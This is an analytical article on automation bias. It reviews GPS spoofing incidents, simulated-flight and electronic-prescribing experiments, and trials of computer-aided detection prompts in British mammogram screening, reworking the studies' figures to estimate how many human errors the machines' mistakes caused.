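| SkAI | Flights affected per day | A few dozen in February 2024, over 1,100 in August 2024, about 900 in April 2026 |
| Traficom | Reports of interference in Finland | 1,704 in 2025, 421 in January and February 2026 |
| Raymaker and colleagues | Episodes of implausible ship movement, late November 2024 to early February 2025 | 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships; 31 hotspots, at least 22 with strong evidence of spoofing |

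The rise in 2024 is clear, but later figures are mixed. SkAI's numbers are also rough, since OPSGROUP puts the summer 2024 average at 1,500 spoofed flights a day. Careen's late 2026 presentation, *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, reports that signal losses in IATA's data have risen 60% since 2023. Counts based on pilots' reports may miss a growing share of cases, because some crews told OPSGROUP that they see spoofing so often they have stopped reporting it.

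The more systematic counts probably miss the cases that are hardest for an operator to notice. A smooth switch from real to false signals may never register as a signal loss, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing. Raymaker and colleagues leave out displacements of less than 5 kilometers, though a ship 2 kilometers off course can still hit a shoal. They also leave out episodes shorter than 30 minutes, and they describe their result as a lower bound.

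### The checks that remain

Ships near land can still find their position without satellites. MSCIO's *ATALANTA Weekly Report* (2025), from a European naval operation, advised ships in the Red Sea that May to consider traditional, non-electronic navigation. To take a visual fix, an officer measures the compass bearings of at least two charted landmarks and draws them as lines on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross. This takes a practiced officer a few minutes, while the ship keeps moving, and it requires good visibility. Radar can measure the distance and direction of a coastline in fog or darkness. But the officer has to recognize the coastline or buoy without help from GPS, the step that went wrong on the Royal Majesty. Neither method works far out at sea, where there are also fewer hazards.

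An airliner's inertial system takes the crew little effort to use in flight, but the position it calculates slowly drifts. It also has to be kept free of GPS data, so at an airport where spoofing is common, the pilots must enter the starting position by hand and, on newer aircraft, switch off the hybrid mode. OPSGROUP suggests that they begin these preparations 45 minutes before they expect interference. It also warns that, contrary to a common belief, disconnecting GPS from the flight management computer does not stop the false data from reaching the terrain warning system.

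Pilots can use ground beacons to find their position without satellites, but this takes more work. Spoofing can disable automatic tuning, so the pilots have to choose and tune the beacons themselves, and in some affected regions the beacons are hundreds of miles apart. Few airlines give their pilots adequate simulator practice for spoofing. A crew can also ask controllers for headings to fly, which shifts the work to the controllers. At the center that logged 2,021 reports, 382 aircraft needed this help. A handheld GPS is an easier check, but it is useful mainly when it disagrees with the aircraft's receiver, since the same false signals can fool both.

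These alternatives can be hardest to use when a crew needs them. On December 25, 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS near Grozny, Russia, and reported "pull up" warnings, while fog made it hard to land using beacons. Hunt writes that the pilots failed twice to land and turned back. The aircraft later lost its primary controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin has said that Russian air defense missiles exploded near the aircraft, so GPS interference was not the main cause. But Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation thinks that without the interference the flight would very probably have landed an hour earlier.

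## Simulated flight and electronic prescribing, where the operator could have checked

A crew with a false satellite position may have no quick way to find the true one, so it is hard to tell how many errors better checking would have prevented. Laboratory experiments can remove this difficulty. In the studies described here, people used an imperfect aid while correct information was on the same screen or a click away, and the experimenters told them which source to believe. Participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice, so being unable to check is not the only reason operators pass on machine errors.

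### An aid that was wrong 12 times in 100

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran a series of flight experiments in the 1990s with support from NASA. Skitka's final report on the project, *Automation*, describes one in which 80 undergraduates each worked alone at a computer that simulated some of the tasks of flying an airliner. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol over a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also watched a map and a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the right button, and they pressed another when their aircraft passed a marker on the map. The eight trials, each about eight minutes long, included 100 of these events in total.

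Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and gave instructions for responding to them. It handled 88 events correctly, gave no message about six, and for another six gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Afterward, every student with the aid remembered this about the gauges and map, although three of the 40 said that the aid was completely reliable too. The students could not know in advance which messages were wrong, but they could check each one by glancing at a gauge or the map.

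| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student ignored all six wrong instructions, and 23% of the students followed every one. The same six unannounced events occurred in both groups, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap between 2.44 and 0.18. Nearly all of the aided students' misses there were therefore propagated errors. (In discussing the result, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses implies 59%.)

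Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better than those without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, summarize the experiment by saying that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true of the events the aid failed to announce but not of the full set. The aided students gained about 11 correct responses on the events the aid got right and lost about 6 on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, the aid would stop helping if it were wrong on about one event in five, close to the 24% in the invented example. The estimate is rough, partly because the scoring was more lenient on the unannounced events, where any button press counted as noticing.

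The students thought the aid had announced about 81% of events when it had announced 94%, so an inflated opinion of it does not explain their errors. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling only after the trials. Any attention the aid saved them did not improve their steering in the joystick task.

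In another experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the pairs did no better than the individuals. On average, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The second member of each pair, the "copilot", read the same messages from the same aid and also had a sheet of multiplication problems to work through. Of the remedies tried, only training about these particular errors made any difference, and it reduced only commission errors, in which students followed a wrong instruction.

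In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew aircraft with electronic cockpit displays. Like the students, the pilots made errors, though those who felt personally accountable for their performance made fewer and checked the automation more often. When they described their decisions afterward, pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A pilot could therefore follow a false message and later report, sincerely, that the instruments had confirmed it. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* may likewise have believed his doubtful testimony that he had compared the GPS with the Loran-C. The finding is also a reason to be careful with any accident report that depends on what operators remember checking.

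### Prescribing with a drug reference one click away

The students in the flight experiments had to steer while they watched the gauges, and they may have had too much to do. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) removed most of that pressure in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study a single task with no time limit, which was to prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated hospital system. Each patient had a brief history and a list of medicines, and the student was supposed to prescribe all of them except one that was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

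Hospital prescribing systems often show an alert when a doctor enters an order that looks unsafe. The students had three versions of this support, each for three patients:

- **No alerts.** The students knew that the system was not checking for errors.
- **Correct alerts.** The system flagged the dangerous medicine and nothing else.
- **Wrong alerts.** The system failed to flag the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead.

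A student who received an alert could remove the medicine, or override the alert and give a reason. Students could open the *Australian Medicines Handbook*, a standard reference, from either the alert or the ordering screen. The experimenters told them that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", that they should always double-check, and that they should trust the handbook if it disagreed with an alert.

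For each version of the support, one patient was a simple case with three medicines, and another was a complex case with eight medicines and more symptoms, test results and allergies to consider. The third was a simple case in which a dose calculation interrupted the student.

| Share of cases | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous medicine missed, simple cases | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
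| Dangerous medicine missed, complex cases | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Dangerous medicine missed, all cases | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe medicine withheld, simple cases | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Safe medicine withheld, complex cases | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| Safe medicine withheld, all cases | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Wrong alerts made the students much worse than they were with no alerts. Neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed the size of the effect.

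The two kinds of error differ in how much of the harm came from the machine. Lyell and colleagues assigned patients to the three versions at random, so the cases the system got wrong were not harder than the others. Without alerts, the students already missed 49.1% of the dangerous medicines, so their own limited knowledge could account for many of the misses. Wrong alerts raised the share to 77.8%, so at least 37% of the misses in those cases were propagated errors. The students rarely withheld safe medicines without alerts, but wrong alerts raised the share from 7.4% to 64.3%, so at least 88% of those errors were propagated.

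At the rates in the table, an alert system could therefore fail to flag up to about 59% of dangerous medicines and still reduce the number that students missed. Correct support did not significantly change how often students withheld safe medicines, so no benefit offset the harm of false alerts. This reasoning assumes that students would respond the same way however often the system failed, which is unlikely when failures are very rare or very common.

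### What the students looked up

The system recorded which pages of the drug reference the students opened and how long they spent on them. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) analyzed these records, leaving out the interrupted cases.

With no alerts, the students opened the page for the dangerous medicine in 47.1% of cases, and with correct alerts they did so in 44.2%. When the alerts were wrong and had not flagged that medicine, they opened its page in only 15.4% of cases, about a third as often as with no alerts. They opened the page for a falsely flagged medicine in 48.9% of cases, so the alerts seem to have steered which medicines they checked. In the terms used for warnings, the students questioned their compliance (trusting an alert) about half the time and their reliance (trusting the absence of one) much less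 often.

Students who checked less made more errors. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the dangerous medicine in 82.8% of cases if they did not open its page and in 45.9% if they did. By coincidence, the percentages for accepting a false alert were the same. The researchers think reduced checking very likely caused some of the errors. However, the students chose whether to look, and those who opened a page may have been more careful or already suspicious.

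Even if the link is causal, reduced checking explains only part of the harm. In the cases the researchers analyzed, students missed 47.1% of dangerous medicines with no alerts and 77.1% with wrong ones, a difference of 30 points. Suppose that students with wrong alerts had opened the relevant page as often as they did with no alerts, while their miss rates with and without the page stayed the same:

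0.471 × 45.9% + 0.529 × 82.8% = 65.4%

This is about 12 points below the actual 77.1%, so fewer page openings would account for 12 of the 30 points. The same calculation with the miss rates from the cases without alerts gives 7 points, so either way fewer page openings would account for less than half of the difference.

Part of the remainder comes from students who opened the right page and still missed the danger. Students who opened the page missed the danger in 35.4% of cases with no alerts and 45.9% with wrong ones. Lyell and colleagues connect this with "looking but not seeing", in which people look at the relevant information but do not process it well enough to notice the conflict. The absence of an alert may also have reassured students who would otherwise have recognized a danger from memory. Among students who did not open the page, the miss rate was 57.5% with no alerts and 82.8%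 with wrong ones.

Viewing times fit the same pattern, although the differences are smaller. When students opened the reference at all, they spent 34% of their time on it with no alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. Students who missed the danger spent 24.7% of their time there, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it. The share fell from 33.6% in simpler cases to 19.5% in complex ones, but complex cases took about twice as long. Students therefore seem to have spent roughly a minute on the reference in both, although complex cases had eight medicines to check instead of three.

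### Attention and the difficulty of checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain over-reliance mainly through attention. They use "complacency" for poor monitoring of an automated system, and they find that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They argue that complacency overlaps with automation bias, which researchers had usually treated as a separate problem, because in both the operator gives too little attention to information that could expose the machine's error. This explanation fits the flight experiments well, since the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges usually did not, so students with an aid could leave the gauges to it. It also allows for operators who look at an instrument without giving it much thought.

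Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research and found automation bias even in people who had only one task. Those tasks usually involved diagnosis, not monitoring, and had high verification complexity, meaning that it was hard to work out whether the machine was right. Verification complexity is the mental part of verification cost. A student could check a message about a gauge by reading the gauge, but to check an alert about a medicine, the student had to read a page about it and compare that page with the patient's conditions, test results and other medicines. Lyell and Coiera suggest that complexity adds up across simultaneous tasks. Several easy checks could then be as demanding as one difficult check, which would explain why bias also appears in the flight experiments.

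The two accounts differ most clearly about an operator with only one task. Removing the other tasks should largely prevent the errors if competition between tasks causes them, but not if the difficulty of the check does. The prescribing experiment supports Lyell and Coiera on this point, since students with a single task and no time limit accepted about as large a share of the false advice as the students who were steering. But the disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because although Parasuraman and Manzey tie complacency to multiple tasks, an attention-based explanation of bias can apply to a single task if people can withhold attention from it.

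The experiment gives less support to verification complexity as the explanation. If harder checks produce more bias, the complex cases should have produced more than the simple ones, and they did not. Lyell and colleagues suggest that even the simple cases may have been difficult enough to trigger the full effect. This is possible, but the experiment had no easier cases to test it. It may also matter that a false alert directed the student to a single medicine, so the student had one main page to read whether the list had three medicines or eight.

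Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias seems to increase with cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, and that reducing the load might help. But a later analysis of the prescribing experiment found that students who missed the dangerous medicines had experienced a lower load than those who caught them. The students who missed them do not seem to have been overwhelmed, and may have made less effort because they expected the system to find the errors. That explanation is closer to the attention-based account. Catching the errors may also have raised the load, since noticing and resolving a conflict is hard work.

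Neither account has decisive support. The single-task results are good evidence that people can over-rely on a machine even when they are not busy, but they do not show how difficult a check must be before people skip it. The wider literature does not settle this either, because few of the studies in the review reported a statistical test of automation bias against a condition without the aid.

### Differences from real work

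The participants in most of these experiments were students, and their mistakes hurt nobody. The medical students received two movie vouchers, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. An experienced doctor would probably recognize more of the dangers without opening the reference. The pilots' errors show that experience does not remove the problem, but the prescribing percentages should not be read as estimates for hospital doctors.

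The experiments also included far more failures than most working systems would produce. The flight aid was wrong on 12% of events, and the prescribing system was wrong for half of the patients for whom it gave alerts, although it was described as "highly accurate". Participants who noticed early failures had reason to become more careful. Operators who see a failure once a year have much less reason, so they might miss a larger share of failures. But people in a laboratory may take less care because they know that no patient or passenger depends on them. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

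In the prescribing experiment, every wrong-alert case combined a missed danger with a false alert. Each patient had exactly one dangerous medicine, so a student who removed the wrongly flagged medicine may have assumed that no danger remained. The 77.8% miss rate might therefore be higher than it would be if the system had missed the danger without raising a false alert. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of checking on the two kinds of error.

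The participants had better evidence than many operators do. The gauges were always right, the drug reference contained the answer, and the experimenters had told everyone to trust these sources over the aid. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer had no such instruction, so if he had compared his two receivers and found them 15 miles apart, he would still have had to work out which one was wrong.

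## Computer prompts in British breast screening trials

A person who reads mammograms (breast X-rays) has no gauge or drug reference to settle a doubtful case. The main evidence is the image, which the machine has also analyzed. In the early 2000s, British researchers tested a prompting tool with professional mammogram readers. On average the tool made no difference, but later studies of the same tool found signs that it helped readers find some cancers and led them to miss others.

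### The task and the tool

A screening case usually has four images, two of each breast. The reader, who may be a radiologist, a trained radiographer or a breast clinician, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Readers in Britain's national program examine at least 5,000 cases a year, and fewer than 1% of the women have cancer. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) distinguish two ways of missing a cancer. The reader may never notice the abnormality, or may notice it and dismiss it as harmless.

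The R2 ImageChecker M1000, which predates today's AI readers, addressed only the first problem. It scanned a digitized copy of the film and placed prompts on spots that looked like a mass or calcifications (small calcium deposits). It gave no opinion on whether a spot was cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in June 1998, and the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes its purpose as marking regions for a second look after the radiologist has finished an initial reading. If readers follow that order, a missing prompt should change nothing, because they have already searched the film themselves.

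The tool found about 90% of cancers in one early test, but it also placed about two prompts on the average case. A reader who checks 100 women's films therefore sees about 200 prompts. At most one or two of the women have cancer, so the reader has to dismiss nearly every prompt as a false alarm.

### A trial with no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) report the main trial in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*. The trial ran at five English screening centers from January 2001 to July 2002. Fifty readers each read 180 cases twice, once with computer prompts and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. The cases included 60 cancers, 40 found at screening and 20 found between screenings. A panel later judged that the original readers had missed those 20.

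Readers missed 24.7% of the cancers without the tool and 24.2% with it. They wrongly recalled 18.3% of the healthy women without it and 18.2% with it. Taylor and colleagues then ran another experiment with cases chosen to favor the tool. They used 44 cancers that a reader had previously missed, giving preference to ones the tool had marked. The 35 readers caught 81% of these cancers with the tool and 78% without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

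The simplest explanation is that readers ignored the prompts. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues tested this in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (2005) by counting how often the same reader made different decisions about the same case in the main trial.

| Type of case | Right only with the tool | Right only without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 147 | 113 |
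| Cancer, missed by the tool | 73 | 89 |
| Healthy, no prompts | 103 | 42 |
| Healthy, one or more prompts | 443 | 495 |

Readers often change their minds between two readings of a difficult film, so a single row in this table means little, but the pattern across the rows is harder to attribute to chance. Most changes improved the decision when the tool was right and worsened it when the tool was wrong. For the cancers, these effects almost canceled out, leaving 18 more correct decisions among 2,988 pairs of readings.

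The clearest effect was on healthy women on whose films the tool placed no prompts. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of them without the tool and 9.7% with it. The lack of prompts seems to have rightly reassured readers about these women.

In a later study, *CAD in mammography* (2008), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues returned to the paper forms on which readers had marked anything that worried them. They analyzed 82 individual cancerous features from the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. With the tool, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to mark a correctly prompted feature as suspicious, and 3.7 points less likely to mark one without a correct prompt. Of the 82 features, 48 had correct prompts and 34 did not, so the overall average hardly changed.

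The forms also showed that in about one in seven recalls of these cancers, the reader had been worried by a harmless spot elsewhere rather than by the cancer. Recall rates therefore overstate how many cancers readers saw.

### When the tool missed most of the cancers

The main trial included only about 15 cancers that the tool had missed, too few to show how readers respond to its failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, therefore put together a set of 60 cases with more of these misses. The set contained 30 cancers, of which the tool had marked 10 correctly, placed prompts only in the wrong places on 11, and left 9 with no prompts at all. Twenty readers from the main trial read the set with the tool, without being told that it would perform much worse than before.

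The readers using the tool caught only 52% of the cancers. The researchers had not planned a comparison group, but the result was so low that they suspected the cases were unusually hard. They recruited 19 other readers to read the same films without the tool, and this group caught 68%.

| Correct decisions | With the tool (20 readers) | Without the tool (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
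| Cancers marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no prompts (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy cases with prompts (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy cases with no prompts (18) | 94% | 88% |

The average reader with the tool missed between four and five more cancers than the average reader without it, and about half of the difference came from the nine cancers with no prompts. On the 20 cancers that the tool missed, readers with the tool missed 61% and readers without it missed 43%. If the two groups were equally good, at least 30% of the misses on those cancers by readers with the tool were propagated errors.

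That is a large assumption because the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the groups. They judged the groups similar in experience and qualifications, although 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it. Qualifications are unlikely to explain the results, since the group with fewer radiologists did better. The groups may still have differed in other ways, such as how cautious they were. The readers with the tool did worse even on the cancers it had marked correctly, where it should have helped them, which is one reason to suspect such a difference. But that gap was small enough to be due to chance.

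The harm was much smaller in the main trial, where each reader worked both with and without the tool. Of the cancers the tool missed, readers missed 57.1% without it and 59.4% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 18-point gap in the follow-up may therefore overstate the harm. However, each set of 60 cases in the main trial had only one or two cancers with no prompts, the kind that gave readers the most trouble in the follow-up.

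Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six of the most experienced readers from the group without the tool looked at the 30 cancers again, this time knowing where each one was. At least two of them could not see several of the cancers even with a magnifying glass. The researchers removed six cancers as probably invisible. Readers caught 61% of the remaining 24 with the tool and 73% without it, so the gap shrank from 16 points to 12 but was still statistically significant. For cancers with no prompts, readers caught 33% with the tool and 54% without it. For those marked in the wrong place, they caught 55% with it and 67% without it.

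Two of the six were cancers that nobody using the tool had recalled. Without the tool, six readers recalled one of them and four recalled the other. The judges could not see these cancers, so some of those readers were probably reacting to something harmless on the film. They were right to recall these cases, but the tool did not necessarily stop anyone else from seeing a cancer.

The tool missed two-thirds of the cancers, up from about a quarter before, and some readers did not notice. Only 10 of the 20 readers filled in the questionnaire afterward. Four of them thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and eight thought the cases were at least as easy as the earlier ones. Five found the prompts more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting.

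Those five had some basis for their view. The tool had placed prompts on only 12 of the 30 healthy cases, compared with 29 to 34 in each set of the main trial. (The researchers give its specificity on the new set as 27%, but 18 healthy cases without prompts out of 30 is 60%.) A tool that misses more cancers and raises fewer false alarms places fewer prompts on both kinds of case, so it can look better to a reader who doesn't know which women have cancer.

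### A stricter threshold for recall

Readers who miss more cancers may have become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue, or they may be demanding stronger evidence before they recall anyone. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to calculate the theory's measures for any task in which people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart. In its simplest form, the theory assumes that every film gives the reader some level of suspicion. The levels for healthy women form one bell curve, and those for women with cancer form another with the same width but a higher average. The reader recalls every woman whose film raises suspicion above a certain threshold.

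The distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and shows how well the reader discriminates:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The group averages in the follow-up were 52% sensitivity and 90% specificity with the tool, and 68% and 86% without it:

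with the tool: d′ = z(0.52) − z(0.10) = 0.05 + 1.28 = 1.33

without the tool: d′ = z(0.68) − z(0.14) = 0.47 + 1.08 = 1.55

The threshold, c, is measured from the point midway between the two peaks. It is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed:

with the tool: c = −(0.05 − 1.28) / 2 = 0.62

without the tool: c = −(0.47 − 1.08) / 2 = 0.31

Discrimination was only slightly worse with the tool, but the threshold was twice as far from the midpoint. If the readers without the tool had kept their d′ of 1.55 but adopted the stricter threshold of 0.62, they would have caught about 56% of the cancers instead of 68%. By this estimate, the stricter threshold accounts for about 12 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, and poorer discrimination accounts for the other 4.

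The split is rough. If the comparison holds the false recall rate at 10% instead of fixing c, the threshold accounts for only about half of the gap. However, the researchers' breakdown of healthy cases implies specificities of about 93% with the tool and 88% without, which do not quite match the overall figures. Using these specificities, d′ is about 1.5 with the tool and 1.6 without, and the threshold accounts for nearly all of the change. The calculation also treats each group as one reader, and it partly depends on a difference in specificity that was not statistically significant.

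Both d′ and the threshold can also be calculated for each type of case. Where the tool had placed prompts only in the wrong places, d′ was almost the same with the tool (1.48) as without it (1.54), but the threshold was stricter with the tool (0.66 compared with 0.36). Where there were no prompts, the threshold was again stricter with the tool (1.18 compared with 0.64), and d′ was lower (0.75 compared with 1.07). These figures are based on 11 and 9 cancers respectively, so only the general pattern deserves much weight.

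A stricter threshold would be expected if readers took a missing prompt as evidence that a doubtful spot was harmless. Alternatively, they may have searched films without prompts less carefully, which would tend to lower d′ because a reader cannot become suspicious of a spot they never look at. Alberdi and colleagues had observers watch readers at work for about a month in total, in the trial and in ordinary screening, and ask them to think aloud. Some readers cited the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. One said of a film with a prompt that "without the prompt I'd probably let it go". The researchers found no direct sign of careless searching but could not rule it out. Either way, readers were using a detection tool for advice on diagnosis, which it was not built to give.

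Readers had some reason to treat a missing prompt as reassuring. Gilbert and colleagues studied a newer version of the tool on about 10,000 ordinary screening cases from 1996. It placed no prompts on 36% of a sample of healthy cases, and it marked 80 of the 85 cancers that screening had found that year. At those rates, if 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, the absence of prompts lowers the chance of cancer from 1 in 125 to about 1 in 750. This calculation overstates the tool's accuracy, because readers had already found these 85 cancers without it. Even so, a missing prompt is evidence against cancer, and the harm comes from giving it too much weight when the reader has already seen something suspicious.

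Gilbert and colleagues argue that the tool did not mislead their readers. The readers recalled 82% of the cancers that the tool prompted correctly and only 15% of those it did not, but that 15% came to 29 women, whom they recalled without the tool's support. This argument is weak because the 29 recalls show that readers sometimes overruled the tool, not how many more cancers they would have recalled without seeing its output. The gap between 82% and 15% does not prove that the tool misled them either, since doctors diagnosed many of the unprompted cancers years later and there may have been little to see in 1996.

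According to Patient Care Online, an American study by Taplin and colleagues found that when the program left a visible lesion unmarked, doctors were less likely to recommend further tests than when they worked without the program. Laboratory studies have since found similar effects. Patterson and Kunar (2024) summarize them in *The message matters* as showing that both misses and false alarms increase when a detection aid fails.

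The size of the effect in ordinary screening is uncertain, because half of the women in the follow-up had cancer, compared with fewer than 1 in 100 normally. Both groups read the same films, so the high proportion of cancers cannot explain the difference between their results, but it may have affected the size of that difference. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cancers and 50 healthy cases to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists there missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists did when they later read all 100 cases together. If readers already need stronger evidence to recall a woman when cancer is rare, a missing prompt might lead them to clear even more doubtful films, or it might make little further difference.

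The tool also failed far more often in the follow-up than in practice, so the 16-point drop suggests what could happen if a tool deteriorated badly and nobody told its users. It is not an estimate of the harm to patients.

### Which readers the tool helped

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the main trial to see whether the tool affected more and less able readers differently. They scored each reader's ability as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 in the readings without the tool. Someone who recalled women at random would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the tool.

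The researchers then used regression to estimate the tool's effect for every combination of ability and difficulty. The results suggested dividing the readers at a score of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5:

- The 44 less discriminating readers improved slightly on the 45 easier cancers. Their sensitivity rose by 0.016 with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028).
- The six most discriminating readers got worse on the 15 harder cancers. Their sensitivity fell by 0.145 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.257).

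The improvement was about 32 more correct recalls out of nearly 2,000 decisions, and the decline was about 13 fewer out of 90.

The second result is striking but fragile. The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were. The confidence intervals do not account for that choice, so they are too narrow. Different dividing lines might have given a smaller effect.

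Luck may also explain part of the 14.5-point drop. The six readers were in the top group because they had done well without the tool, and people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time. Without the tool, they caught 40% of the harder cancers, while the other 44 readers caught 29%. If that whole gap had been luck, the six would have dropped about 11 points on a second reading even if the tool had no effect, leaving only 3 or 4 points to explain. That is an extreme assumption, since some of the six were surely better readers.

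Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck had much influence, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity. But the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08), so this is weak support for their view. The 2008 study of individual features is better evidence because it averaged each reader's ability over both readings, which avoids most of the problem. It still found that the best 10% to 20% of readers did worse with the tool on features of medium difficulty. However, it used the same readers and films, so it does not independently confirm the result.

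It is also unclear why the best readers would do worse. If missing prompts had misled them, they should have done worse mainly on the cancers that the tool missed. Povyakalo and colleagues separately analysed the cancers the tool had marked correctly and those it had not, and found no significant effect on these six readers in either group, but there may have been too few decisions to detect one. False prompts may also have distracted readers who did not need the help.

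### Shared blind spots

Even readers who made perfect use of the tool would have gained less than its accuracy suggests, because it tended to miss the same cancers they did. Strigini and colleagues include this in a model of the tool's intended use, in which the reader and the tool search the film separately and a cancer goes unnoticed only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(tool misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

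The first part is the chance that the reader and the tool both miss a cancer if they fail independently. The covariance measures how much the tool's chance of missing a cancer rises and falls with the reader's. Suppose half of all cancers are easy and half are hard, and that the reader and the tool each miss none of the easy ones and, independently, 50% of the hard ones. Both then miss 25% of the hard cancers, or 12.5% of all cancers. Each misses 25% overall, and multiplying those two rates gives about 6%, so the covariance is the other 6 points. If the cancers that were hard for the tool were easy for the reader, and vice versa, the covariance would be minus 6 points and they would never both miss the same cancer.

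The main trial is close to the first version of the example. The tool missed 25% of the cancers and readers working alone missed 24.7%, so if their failures were independent, both would have missed the cancer in 6.2% of readings. Both actually missed it in 14.3%, so the covariance was about 8 percentage points. In the 2013 analysis, the tool correctly marked about four in five of the cancers that were easier for readers but only about a quarter of the harder ones.

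If readers had acted on every correct prompt and still found every cancer they found unaided, the tool would have reduced the share of cancers they missed from 24.7% to 14.3%. If the tool's misses had been independent of the readers' misses, the share would have fallen to 6.2%. The tool missed 58% of the cancers that readers missed, so a much cruder tool that missed 58% of all cancers at random would have helped such readers just as much.

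These figures are for final decisions, whereas the model's equation covers only the search. Some of the readers' misses were cancers they saw and dismissed, and a prompt may not have changed their minds. In practice, readers using the tool missed 12.4% of the cancers it marked correctly, compared with 14.0% of the same cancers without it.

Readers and the tool tended to miss the same cancers, which also explains most of the gap between readers' miss rates when the tool was wrong and when it was right. The gap was 47 percentage points when readers used the tool (59.4% compared with 12.4%) and 43 points when the same readers examined the same cancers without seeing its output.

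Strigini and colleagues doubt that readers follow the intended procedure, since a prompt may influence how they judge a spot as well as whether they notice it. The team-failure equation avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about how readers use the tool. When cancers vary in difficulty, the equation has its own covariance term, which shows whether the tool fails most often on the cancers where its failure most affects the reader's decision. In the researchers' made-up figures for ordinary screening, readers would miss 16.6% of cancers if the tool were always right. The tool's average error rate multiplied by its average influence adds 0.9 percentage points. The covariance adds another 1.4 because the tool errs most often on difficult cancers, where it has the most influence. An estimate based on averages alone would leave out more than half of the additional misses caused by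 the tool's errors.

Two human readers also miss some of the same cancers. The spread of difficulty among the 60 cancers implies that two randomly chosen readers working without the tool would both miss about 14% of them, almost exactly the same as one reader and the tool. But a second reader can recall a woman whom the first has passed, at least in centers where either reader's decision is enough, while a correct prompt has no effect unless the reader acts on it.

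Single reading with computer-aided detection was nevertheless a serious alternative to two readers, because it would save a radiologist's time. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial of 31,057 women that compared the two arrangements. According to a later review, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, both arrangements found equal numbers of cancers, but one reader with the tool recalled significantly more healthy women for tests. The trial could not show whether missing prompts had misled anyone, because it compared one reader using the tool with two readers, not with one reader working alone.

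## Artificial intelligence in breast screening, 2023 to 2026

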